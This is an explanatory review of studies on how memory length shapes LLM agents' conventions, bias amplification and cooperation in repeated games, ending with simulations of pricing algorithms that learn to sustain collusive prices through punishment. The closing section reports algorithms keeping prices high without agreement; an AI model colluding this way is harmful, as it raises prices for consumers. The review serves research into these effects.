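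| Memory window | Settling time, decentralised | Settling time, centralised | Final matches, decentralised | Final matches, centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 419 rounds | 926 rounds | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 482 rounds | 284 rounds | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 615 rounds | 190 rounds | 85.2% | 89.1% |

Agents with a longer memory settled on a convention more slowly in decentralised networks but faster in centralised ones, so an experimenter who tested only one type of network would have missed this difference. The reversal appears at thresholds from 0.25 to 1.5 letters, so it does not depend on the exact threshold of 0.5.

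However, a run can settle quickly with several letters still in use. Longer memory left more letters in use on both types of network, and centralised networks kept more letters than decentralised ones. With a window of 10, clusters in the centralised networks soon agreed internally, but often on different letters, and then stopped changing. Lin, Ren and colleagues, in *Naming Game on small-world networks*, found that clustering slows convergence in the rule-based game. Their result appears to conflict with this quick settling, but they measured progress towards a single shared word, which the quickly settling clusters often never reached.

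It is less certain that the surviving letters would have lasted in longer runs. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert based their run length partly on results from the rule-based game, in which the time to consensus grows roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.4. But a rule-based agent forgets every competing word after one success, while an agent with a memory window of 10 still sees old failures for another ten meetings. Some of the runs with long memories may have needed more time to reach consensus.

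### Fictitious play

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also looked for a simple rule that would describe how the agents used their records. The best fit was fictitious play, a rule from game theory. An agent that follows it assumes that partners will keep choosing as they have in the past, and picks the best response. The value of letter *i* at time *t* is

$$U_t(i) = 100\,b_t(i) - 50\,[1 - b_t(i)]$$

where $b_t(i)$ is the share of partners' choices in the memory window that were *i*. The numbers 100 and −50 are the payoffs for a match and a mismatch.

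The researchers compared fictitious play with reinforcement learning, in which an agent values each letter by the average payoff it has received from choosing that letter. The two rules can value the same letters differently. Suppose an agent chose M when its partner chose Y, then P when its partner chose P, then P when its partner chose J. Y, P and J each make up a third of the partners' choices, so fictitious play gives all three a value of 0 and every other letter −50. Reinforcement learning gives P a value of 25, the average of one gain of 100 and one loss of 50. It gives M −50 and the letters the agent has never chosen 0, so P alone has the highest value.

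Both rules predicted the agents' choices far better than chance, but fictitious play assigned higher probabilities to the choices the agents made. It did so at all three memory windows, and the gap was largest at a window of 2. The agents apparently relied more on what their partners had done than on which of their own choices had succeeded.

Under this formula, a long memory can also slow change. Suppose that an agent's record contains only P and that all its neighbours switch to M. With a window of 2, M ties with P after one meeting and leads after two. With a window of 10, M ties after five meetings and leads after six. Meanwhile the agent keeps choosing P, which adds P to its neighbours' records and may draw some of them back.

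This inertia should cause the most trouble for agents that bridge clusters, because their records mix the letters of different groups. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that these agents matched their partners less often than others on the same network, and that the gap was smaller with a window of 2 than with a window of 10. Agents in tightly clustered neighbourhoods did better than others and benefited more from a long memory. Their few neighbours tended to use the same letter, so a longer record gave them more evidence for it. The researchers suggest that agents in clusters with a window of 2 see too little of this evidence to commit to a local letter, which would explain the 926 rounds.

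Fictitious play cannot explain a collective bias, though, because it treats all letters alike. In the top row of the mirror-image table, the agent's partners have chosen Q once and M once, so the rule gives both letters the same value and predicts an even split. Llama 3.1 chose M 84.8% of the time after one of these histories and 54.9% after the other, and its preference was strongest in this tied case. The rule also ignores order, whereas Llama 3.1 usually followed its latest partner when the count was tied. This comparison shows that the fit leaves out something that can decide which letter wins, but not that the fit was wrong, because Gemini may break ties differently.

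### The missing condition without memory

None of the networked runs used a memory window of zero, but Mehdizadeh and Hilbert separately tested the model's choices without any history, which allows an estimate of what such runs would have shown. An agent without memory receives essentially the same prompt in every round, so its choices always come from the same distribution. Gemini's first choices were spread almost evenly over the ten letters, so two such agents would match about once in ten meetings, however long the run lasted. If the only options were Q and M and the model chose each equally often, they would match about half the time.

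The contrast with the final match rates of 85% or more is good evidence that agents need some memory to agree when the model has no initial favourite. This inference is sound only if nothing else in the prompt, such as a running score, carries information about the past. It does not apply to cases like the full alphabet, where the agents all picked A from the start.

Agents appear to need little memory. On decentralised networks, remembering two meetings was enough for almost perfect matching, and every increase beyond that reduced matching. Even ten remembered meetings add little text to the prompt, so prompt length alone seems unlikely to explain the reversal between networks.

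All the full runs used one model, Gemini. As a check, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert took 240 decisions from rounds 100 to 200, before most runs had reached full agreement, and gave the same histories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95.4% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 94.2%. This suggests that the models use their records in similar ways, but not that their populations would behave alike. In the game with Q and M, there was a lean of about six percentage points at the third meeting, and M went on to win every run. A disagreement on one choice in twenty could have a similar effect if it consistently favoured the same letter.

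### How group size changes a bias

The lead that M gains in the early meetings is an average, and in a small group luck can overcome it. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how the outcome depends on the number of agents. Running a language model for every decision would have been too expensive for large groups, so they first measured the model's response to every possible memory. With two words and a window of *H* meetings, each entry can take four forms, and the number of possible records, including the empty one, is

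$$\frac{4^{H+1}-1}{3}$$

With a memory window of 5, an agent can have 1,365 possible records. For each one, the researchers obtained the language model's probability of choosing each word and stored it in a table. A simulated agent then only had to look up its current record and draw a word using the stored probabilities. The simulations closely matched runs in which the language model made every choice. The method works best for short memories, because a window of 10 would require about 1.4 million records.

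Flint and colleagues tested four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) on eleven pairs of words associated with social stereotypes, such as "her" and "his". In groups of 24, interaction created some preferences where single agents were neutral, amplified some that single agents already had, and reversed others. For example, a single Llama agent with no history preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

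In simulations of the rule-based naming game, agents with a fixed preference for one word, whatever they remembered, only ever amplified that preference. Creating or reversing a preference requires agents whose preferences change with their history, as the language models' did.

The direction of the change depended on the model. Single agents of all four models started with almost the same preference between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ and Phi agents converged on "her", while groups of GPT and Llama agents converged on "his". The convention that wins with one model therefore cannot be assumed to win with another.

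Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in about 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

To explain this, Flint and colleagues calculated what would happen in an infinitely large population, where individual strokes of luck cancel out. This is called a mean-field approximation. If $x_k$ is the share of agents whose record is currently *k*, it changes according to

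$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_i \sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j)$$

The first term covers agents that leave state *k* because a meeting changes their record. The double sum covers agents that enter it. An agent with record *i* meets one with record *j* with probability $x_i x_j$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that this meeting leaves the agent with record *k*. The equation describes how the mix of memories in the population changes, and the words agents choose follow from that mix.

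The population can stop changing when every record contains only the same word. Flint and colleagues checked whether this agreement was stable, meaning that the population would return to it after a small disturbance. For most pairs of words, agreement on the favoured word was stable, and for some of these pairs agreement on the other word was stable too. When both are stable, the winner depends on the starting mix, and a population that begins with empty records settles on the favoured word. The equation also accounted for two exceptions. Large Llama populations never agreed on "less" or "more", because agreement on either word was unstable, and they also failed to agree on "old" or "young".

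Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, removed the rewards from the game and found that GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents still reached agreement. In each meeting, one agent named an object and the other only added the name to its memory. Even an agent with no preference must say some name, and the listener treats that arbitrary choice as evidence. A few early choices can spread this way until the whole group agrees.

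Tanaka's simplified mathematical model gives the approximate probability that a slightly favoured name wins:

$$\Pr(\text{win}) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-mNh/\alpha}}$$

Here *N* is the number of agents, *h* is the strength of the bias, *m* is the number of names in each message and *α* is how far one message shifts the listener. For example, with *h* = 0.01, *m* = 1 and *α* = 0.5, the favoured name wins about 54% of the time among 8 agents and practically always among 800. Tanaka saw the same pattern with GPT-4o agents that could call the object "Dog" or "Cat". The winner varied between runs with 8 agents but was consistently "Cat" with 800.

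With a shorter memory window, each new entry makes up a larger part of the record and may shift the agent more, which would correspond to a larger *α* in the formula. If so, shorter memories should also make the outcome depend more on chance.

### Remembering the same neighbours

In a large group with random pairing, an agent's record describes partners it will probably never meet again, while on a sparse network it describes the few agents it will keep meeting. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters by using the stored responses of the same four models, with a memory window of 5, to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents.

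The type of network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that reliably reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With random pairing, its agents settled on "she" rather than "he" in at least 95% of runs, but when each agent had only four neighbours, "he" won 71% to 100% of runs, depending on population size.

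For Llama's "old" and "young", agreement depended on the network. No run with random pairing reached agreement, while every run did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. Passaro and colleagues then reshuffled the links before every meeting, so that agents no longer kept meeting the same partners, but left the memory window, the responses to each record and the number of links unchanged. None of the 300 runs at each population size reached agreement. In this case, memory produced agreement only when agents kept meeting the same partners.

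However, fixed neighbours did not help large Llama populations agree on "less" or "more". In most combinations where agents agreed with both fixed and reshuffled links, they agreed faster when the links were reshuffled. Passaro and colleagues suggest that fixed neighbourhoods sustain local agreements that conflict with the rest of the population, much as the clusters did in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's runs. But Passaro and colleagues kept the memory window at 5 throughout, so the evidence that a longer window has opposite effects on different networks still comes from groups of 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

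## How memory changes cooperation in repeated games

All the agents in a naming game want to match, so memory only has to help them find the same word. Cooperation is harder because an agent can often gain at its partner's expense. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version Liu and colleagues used in *The Memory Curse*, both earn 200 points if they cooperate and 100 if they defect. If only one defects, it earns 300 and its partner earns less than 100. In a single round, an agent earns more points by defecting, whatever its partner does.

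Repeated play can make cooperation worthwhile, but only if the players remember earlier rounds. Suppose each round has a 99% chance of being followed by another, and a player's partner never cooperates again once the player defects. By defecting, the player gains 100 points immediately but loses 100 in every later round, of which there will be 99 on average. If the partner has no memory, it cannot respond to the defection, so the player loses nothing in later rounds. As *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (2022) explains, a player who remembers nothing can only follow an unconditional strategy, such as cooperating with a fixed probability.

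Reciprocity therefore needs some memory, but this argument does not settle whether 80 remembered rounds are better than two.

### From no memory to eighty rounds

Liu and colleagues tested seven open-weight models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games. In the Public Goods Game, three agents each keep one point or put it into a pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally, so contributing a point returns only half a point to the contributor. But each agent ends up with 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if none do.

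In the Traveler's Dilemma, two agents each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the lower claimant receives the lower claim plus 2 points, and the higher claimant receives the lower claim minus 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. In the Trust Game, each agent receives 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. The two roles have different payoffs when only one agent cooperates.

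All the agents in a game were copies of one model. Liu and colleagues gave each agent the rules and everyone's actions and points from the latest rounds. They also told it that another round would follow with a probability of 99%, that the other player would see its choice in future rounds, and that its goal was to maximise its long-run total. The agent wrote brief reasoning before choosing. They ran each of the 28 combinations of model and game three times at each of nine memory windows, with up to 500 rounds per run.

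The table shows the percentage of choices that were cooperative in seven of these combinations, and the average over all 28.

| Model and game | Window 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Traveler's Dilemma | 25.9 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 34.7 | 8.0 |
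| Llama 4 Scout, Public Goods Game | 3.8 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 63.1 | 45.8 |
| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Trust Game | 0.2 | 100.0 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Public Goods Game | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Average of all 28 combinations | 23 | 72 | 77 | 62 | 50 |

Cooperation was usually low without memory, rose sharply with one or two remembered rounds, and then often declined as memory grew longer. Liu and colleagues call this decline the memory curse and find it in 18 of the 28 combinations. In nine of those 18, cooperation peaked with one remembered round. But remembering only one round could also suppress cooperation. In the Public Goods Game, Gemma-3-12B never contributed when it remembered one round, but contributed 74.0% of the time when it remembered two.

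The 18 declines vary greatly in size. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate in the Trust Game fell by 85 percentage points between memory windows of 2 and 80, while Mistral-7B's fell by three. The outcome depends as much on the game as on the model. Llama 3.3's cooperation collapsed in the Trust Game but was almost perfect in the other three games at every window from 1 upwards.

Liu and colleagues call the other ten combinations memory-immune, reporting at least 95% cooperation at all windows. This slightly overstates the results, because nearly all of them fell below 95% without memory, and Qwen's cooperation in the Trust Game dropped to 90.2% at a window of 10.

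Five of the ten are in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agents cooperated in almost every round as soon as they had any memory. Their records contained almost no defections, so a longer window could only show them more cooperation. Liu and colleagues suggest that such models notice defection but override it, because the word "defection" appears in up to about 90% of some models' reasoning. In a game without defections, though, those mentions must be about what might happen. These results don't show how the agents would have reacted to an actual defection.

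With only three runs per window, chance can also have a large effect on the results. In the Traveler's Dilemma with a window of 20, Gemma's average of 68.6% had a standard deviation of 41.4 points, so its runs must have ended very differently. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 5.2% of the time in the Public Goods Game with a window of 80, but 21.2% of the time with the same set-up in another part of the study. Small differences between neighbouring windows may well be due to chance, but the overall decline is too large and too common to be explained that way.

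### False records of cooperation

Liu and colleagues used the Trust Game to test the rewritten histories described earlier. Every prompt contained 80 rounds of history, in which invented cooperative rounds replaced the older ones.

| Model | Plain window of 2 | 80 real rounds | 78 false, 2 real | 40 false, 40 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 84.0% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 36.3% | 13.5% |
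| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 97.4% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.0% | 2.2% | 87.9% | 11.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 45.4% | 28.5% |

At this fixed length, Llama 4 Scout's cooperation ranged from 2.2% to 87.9%, so length cannot be the only cause. All five models also cooperated more with 78 false records than with a plain window of 2, which showed them the same number of real rounds and nothing else. The false records must therefore have encouraged cooperation in addition to hiding past defections.

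Raising cooperation also took many false rounds. When half the history was false, Gemma and Llama 4 Scout cooperated little more than when all of it was real. The real rounds always came last in the prompt, so a long recent run of defections may have outweighed the friendlier false rounds before it.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, Liu and colleagues also tried filler that mixed full cooperation with full defection, in proportions that mirrored the original play. The result was clearest for GPT-OSS-20B. With two real rounds, it cooperated 41.8% of the time after cooperative filler, close to its 42.0% with a plain window of 2. After mixed filler it cooperated 3.1% of the time, close to its 2.7% with 80 real rounds. For this model, the defections in the longer history appear to explain nearly all of the drop in cooperation, and the added length none of it.

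Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout cooperated almost perfectly with either kind of filler. But if the mixed filler matched each model's own play, their histories would have contained hardly any defections in both cases. None of the tests used neutral text as filler.

### Partners with unequal memories

The games that mix short and long memories, described earlier, test whether agents defect merely because a game is going badly for everyone. In the Trust Game, with all five models tested, the agent with a window of 2 cooperated 10 to 28 percentage points more than its partner with a window of 80. With Llama 4 Scout, for instance, the short-memory agent cooperated 32.3% of the time and its partner 4.2%.

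Player 1 always had the short memory, and payoffs in the Trust Game depend on the player's role, so some of the gap may come from the role.

The Public Goods Game avoids this problem because its three players have identical payoffs. In groups with one short-memory agent and two long-memory agents, the short-memory agent contributed more with GPT-OSS-20B (37.7% versus 5.0%) and Mistral-7B (70.6% versus 48.8%). The gap was five points with Gemma and less than one point with the two Llama models.

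Liu and colleagues also argue that long-memory agents spread distrust through their group. The GPT-OSS-20B results fit this account: the contribution rate fell from 47.4% in groups with only short memories to 28.2% with one long-memory agent and 15.9% with two. The Llama 4 Scout results don't fit, because mixed groups contributed 89% to 90% of the time, more than groups with only short memories (82.6%) or only long ones (45.8%). The 45.8% figure has a standard deviation of 24 points, so chance may explain part of this pattern.

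### Reasoning before the choice

A model might defect after a long record of defections simply because it continues the pattern in its prompt. To test whether written reasoning also plays a part, Liu and colleagues told the agents to output only their action. Averaged over the 28 combinations, cooperation then fell from 75% at a window of 2 to 60% at a window of 80, roughly half the decline seen with written reasoning (77% to 50%).

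The paper highlights the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation the most. At a window of 80, Llama 3.3 cooperated 6.9% of the time in the Trust Game with reasoning and 100% without it. Reasoning increased cooperation in other games. Gemma contributed 53.0% of the time in the Public Goods Game when it reasoned first and never when it did not. The two GPT-OSS models are built to reason before they answer, so an instruction to give only the action may not have stopped them from reasoning.

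Reasoning has an even larger effect when the models have no memory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a memory window of 0, they cooperated between 3% and 82% of the time with reasoning and between 87% and 100% without it, so having no history does not generally lead to low cooperation in this game. In the Trust Game, cooperation without memory stayed below 15% with or without reasoning.

Liu and colleagues also found some evidence of why cooperation collapses in what the agents wrote. In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, words such as "trust" and "mutual" fell from 35.6 to 15.3 per 1,000 when the window grew from 2 to 80, and words such as "betray" and "risk" also became slightly rarer. The researchers conclude that long histories make agents less forward-looking rather than more suspicious. But agents stuck in mutual defection have little cooperation to write about, so the collapse itself could have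 caused the change in wording.

To test the direction of cause, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 pieces of reasoning from the Public Goods Game. They selected texts that dwelt on the future, without regard to the action at the end. The fine-tuned model cooperated far more at a window of 80:

- Prisoner's Dilemma: from 85.3% to 100%
- Public Goods Game: from 50.3% to 99.9%
- Traveler's Dilemma: from 16.6% to 95.9%
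- Trust Game: from 34.8% to 100%

This shows that a model as small as Mistral-7B can cooperate despite a long history. It is weaker evidence that a lack of forward-looking thought had prevented cooperation, because 98% of the selected texts ended in cooperation, and the model may simply have learned to cooperate. It must have learned more than to write "A0", the label of the cooperative action in its training texts, because in the Traveler's Dilemma that label stands for the lowest claim. In the other two new games, though, A0 is again the cooperative action. Training a second model on cooperative texts that did not mention the future would have helped to separate the explanations, but Liu and colleagues report no such comparison.

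### The part played by training

Several of the same researchers later asked at which stage of training the decline begins. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven small models, of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, at three stages of training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers, and the third stage rewards answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds, with a memory window of 2 or 40.

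Across six games with two options each, the longer window lowered cooperation by about 1 point in the base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after the last stage. Cooperation rose in five of the seven base models but fell in all seven models at both later stages. Training models to act as assistants seems to make the decline larger, and most of the change comes with supervised fine-tuning. The difference between the two later stages is small enough to be due to chance. These declines are much smaller than in *The Memory Curse*, where average cooperation fell by 24 points between the same two windows, although the games and models were different.

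The *Coopshift* experiments also gave the fine-tuned models real histories from earlier Public Goods Games and asked for one new decision, with the history either shown or hidden. When the prompt said that the game would probably continue, showing the history lowered contributions by 16 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 22 after the last stage. Hiding the history also shortened the prompt, so the comparison does not control for prompt length.

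In another version, the models were told in the prompt that this was the final round, so punishing a partner couldn't influence its later behaviour. Showing the history still lowered average contributions by 16 and 12 points. The results varied widely between models, especially after the last stage, but they suggest that the models were reacting to what had happened as well as planning ahead.

The forward-looking explanation is therefore incomplete. With scripted histories, telling agents that there was a 99% chance of another round, rather than that this was the final round, raised cooperation by 15 points in a game about sharing a limited resource. The same change made no difference on average in the Public Goods Game, the source of the fine-tuning texts.

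### A crowd that can move away

These experiments all used small groups and open models well behind the current frontier. *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) studied a larger population and found that even a minimal memory reduced cooperation. It placed 100 agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a square plane that wraps around at the edges. At each of 500 steps, every agent chose whether to cooperate or defect and where to move, then played the Prisoner's Dilemma with every agent within a certain radius.

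Agent *i*'s score for a step is

$$G_i = \sum_{j} \frac{g(s_i,s_j)}{1+d_{ij}}$$

where $g(s_i,s_j)$ is the payoff from neighbour *j* and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, so close neighbours matter most. Mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection −1. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator gets −2. Memory length here is the number of past meetings an agent sees with each neighbour.

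In the main version, the prompt also gave each agent a personality, described by scores on five traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism. In a second version, the researchers left the personalities out.

| Remembered meetings per neighbour | Cooperation, with personalities | Neighbours, with personalities | Cooperation, without | Neighbours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 17.6 | 96% | 15.8 |
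| 1 | 26% | 3.8 | 83% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 14% | 2.7 | 75% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 8% | 2.5 | 51% | 7.1 |

Agents with personalities but no memory gathered in large cooperative clusters. When they remembered one meeting, clusters kept forming and collapsing, and when they remembered three, the population scattered into isolated defectors. These defectors were slightly further apart than they would be if placed at random, which would give each agent about 3.1 neighbours.

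The result seems to contradict *The Memory Curse*, in which going from no remembered rounds to one usually raised cooperation. This is partly because the two studies mean different things by "no memory". An agent in the moving crowd always sees each neighbour's current strategy, even if it remembers no meetings, so it knows roughly as much as an agent with a one-round window in the two-player game. With that window, all seven models cooperated at least 99% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both studies therefore found high cooperation when agents saw only the latest move.

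The order of the output may also matter. Gemini had to state its strategy before its reason, which resembles the runs without written reasoning in *The Memory Curse*. Those runs also had high cooperation at a window of 0.

Results still differ across studies on what happens when agents see slightly more history. Personalities explain much of why cooperation collapsed so quickly, since removing them raised cooperation with one remembered meeting from 26% to 83%. Agents with low agreeableness tended to defect, and Hishiki and colleagues argue that these agents spread distrust, which memory then preserves. The two-player games had no such agents, because every player was a copy with the same instructions. Personalities can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation also declined without them, though that version had only three runs.

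Chance errors are another possible explanation. The program flips 3% of strategies at random, so if an agent's seven neighbours all intend to cooperate, there is still a 19% chance that at least one of their latest moves is an accidental defection. If the agent remembers three moves for each neighbour, the chance rises to 47%. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, most models never defected when they had any memory, so a longer record gave them no defections to respond to.

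In a larger population, an agent also has to choose one strategy for all its neighbours. If it defects to punish one, it harms the others too, and they may remember it. In a two-player game, defection damages only the relationship between those two players.

Movement and payoffs add to this. An agent with no neighbours scores zero, which is better than the −1 for mutual defection, so distrustful agents have a reason to leave. In *The Memory Curse*, players could not leave, and mutual defection still earned them points. The prompts also differed. Gemini's only goal was to maximise its cumulative payoff, while the two-player prompt stated that the game would probably continue and that the partner would see each choice.

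The model itself may be responsible, since *The Memory Curse* did not test Gemini. The first version of the crowd study included a smaller Google model, Gemma 3 4B, whose agents cooperated about 28% of the time without memory and more with longer memories. A revised version of the paper omits this comparison pending further validation, so it only weakly supports a difference between models. Testing Gemini in the two-player game, and repeating the crowd study without movement or random errors, would show which of these differences matter most.

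Hishiki and colleagues favour an explanation based on how the model interprets its memories. They scored the tone of sentences about the past in the agents' stated reasons, from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The average fell from +0.60 with no memory to −0.24 with three remembered meetings. It also fell in the first 30 steps, from +0.49 to −0.09, before the population had settled. This makes it less likely that the agents were merely describing a completed collapse. But cooperation may already have begun to differ by then, and the agents wrote each reason after choosing.

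### Students with a limited record

Experimenters can't delete a person's memories of earlier rounds, but they can limit their use by keeping partners anonymous. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) divided 368 students into 46 groups of eight. The students played 150 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with anonymous partners who changed at random every round. Before each choice, each student saw their last *L* encounters with the current partner, where *L* ranged from 0 to 4. Students might remember other rounds, but they could not tell which ones they had played with that partner.

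In all conditions, about half the choices were cooperative at the start. Without a record, cooperation fell to about 10%. With a record of any length, it eventually rose above 50%, and it was highest, at about 60%, when students saw two encounters. Cooperation was significantly higher with two encounters than with four, but did not differ significantly between two and either one or three.

Ma and colleagues explain the peak with two opposing effects. In their model, a student who responds to the partner's past behaviour cooperates with probability

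$$P = \left(\frac{n}{L}\right)^{\alpha L}\left(1-\sigma^{L}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of times the partner cooperated in the *L* encounters shown. The researchers fitted the two constants to the results, which gave α ≈ 0.097 and σ ≈ 0.30.

The first factor describes how much remembered defections damage cooperation. If the partner cooperated half the time, it equals 0.87 with two remembered encounters and 0.76 with four, so the same mixed behaviour does more damage when the record is longer. The second factor describes how stable cooperation is between partners who have never defected on each other. It rises from 0.70 with one encounter to 0.91 with two and 0.99 with four. A longer memory therefore makes established cooperation more stable, but also makes cooperation harder to restore after defections. The students' choices fit this account, since those who saw only one encounter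 were the most likely to return to cooperation after mutual defection.

Something similar may explain why some language-model agents cooperate perfectly at every window while cooperation among others collapses. The human evidence covers a much smaller range of memory lengths, however. Four encounters is short compared with the 80-round window in *The Memory Curse*, where average cooperation fell by about 9 points between windows of 2 and 5 and by another 18 between 5 and 80. Ma and colleagues' results don't show whether cooperation would fall as far among people who could see 80 rounds.

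Other theoretical work suggests that longer memory favors cooperation. In the evolutionary models in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2024), perfect memory leads to systematically more cooperation. But this memory covers the payoffs players use to judge whether to keep a strategy, not the record they consult before each move.

"No memory" also means something different for the students than for language-model agents. The students' cooperation started at about 50% and declined over many rounds, presumably because they learned from experience that generosity went unrewarded. An agent with a window of 0 cannot learn this way.

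## Testing whether pricing programs collude by removing their memory

Two shops that sell similar products face a dilemma like the one in repeated cooperation games. They earn the most together if both keep prices high, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the other. Many firms now let software set their prices, and competition authorities fear that the programs could learn to keep prices high without an agreement between the firms. Economists have looked for this in simulated markets, and some have removed the programs' memory to find out what keeps prices high.

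Economists define collusion as high prices sustained by a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives each firm a reason not to cut its price (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*). Such a scheme needs memory, as reciprocity does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a seller can only punish a price cut that it has a record of.

### When a threat is enough

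Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, describe a small market that shows when punishment works. Two sellers each pay 1 to make a unit, and customers choose between the two products and buying nothing. The share of customers who buy from seller *i* is

$$d_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1+e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prices. The competitive price is about 1.47. If both sellers charge it, neither can earn more in that period by changing its price alone. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is about 1.92. If these are the only two prices allowed and there are 1,000 potential customers, the formula gives a seller these profits per period:

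| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.92 | 337 | 118 |
| Seller charges 1.47 | 368 | 223 |

Suppose both sellers follow a simple rule: charge 1.92 if both prices were the same in the last period, and 1.47 otherwise. A seller that undercuts earns 368 instead of 337. In the next period both charge 1.47, so it earns 223 instead of 337, and then both go back to 1.92. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a seller gives to profit one period later. The cut does not pay if

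$$368 + 223\,\delta < 337 + 337\,\delta, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta > \frac{31}{114} \approx 0.27$$

With δ = 0.95, the cut brings in 31 now and costs 108 in the next period. This rule needs only one period of memory, and a learning algorithm can find a similar rule by itself. The algorithm in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) learned to punish a deviation for a single period. If the punishment lasted forever, the threshold would fall to 0.21. A seller that can choose among more prices gains more from a well-chosen cut, and Calvano and colleagues put the threshold for permanent punishment in their version of this market at about 0.40.

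Without memory, the rival's next price can't depend on the seller's current price. The seller then earns more by charging 1.47 whatever the rival charges (368 rather than 337, or 223 rather than 118), so two sellers that choose well will both charge 1.47. The same happens if δ is zero, because a seller that gives future profits no weight isn't deterred by the prospect of losing them. An experimenter can therefore test for collusion by removing either the memory or the weight on future profits.

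### Programs with one period of memory

Calvano and colleagues ran both tests on Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and error. The program keeps a table with an estimated value for every price in every situation, or state. Here the state is the pair of prices from the last period. After charging price *a* in state *s*, earning profit π and arriving in state *s′*, the program updates one entry:

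$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 states and 3,375 entries. The program usually charges the price with the highest value, but it sometimes explores by picking a price at random, less often as time goes on. A simulation ended once neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods, and the researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each setting.

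They measured the outcome as

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi^{N}}{\pi^{M}-\pi^{N}}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^{N}$ the competitive profit and $\pi^{M}$ the monopoly profit. A value of 0 means competition and 1 means perfect collusion. Across all the settings of α and exploration they tried, Δ was between 70% and 90%.

The researchers then took trained pairs, forced one program to cut its price for one period and let both carry on. The other program lowered its price too, from 1.78 to about 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. In most cases, prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The program that made the forced cut ended up worse off more than 95% of the time, typically losing 3% to 4% of its discounted profits.

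Without memory, the programs reached only a modest Δ, slightly above the roughly 12% that the list of allowed prices produces by itself. (The list did not include the exact competitive price, and the next price up gives a Δ of about 12%.) Lowering δ to 0.35 reduced Δ to 16%. Calvano and colleagues conclude that the programs price competitively when that is the only rational choice, so the high prices in the main experiment must come from more sophisticated strategies.

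Removing memory left the programs unable to punish, but it also made their learning problem much easier, so the test does not isolate the effect of punishment. Without the last period's prices there is only one state, and the table shrinks from 3,375 entries to 15. Each entry then gets far more updates for the same amount of exploration, and better learning could also have lowered prices. The programs also kept some information about the past, since their tables still reflected the profits they had earned since the start.

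### High prices without memory

In a 2008 simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learning programs chose how much to produce. The programs held back output, which raises prices, and they held back even more when they had no memory and ignored the future, a result that threats cannot explain. Calvano and colleagues suspect that the programs had failed to learn their best strategy.

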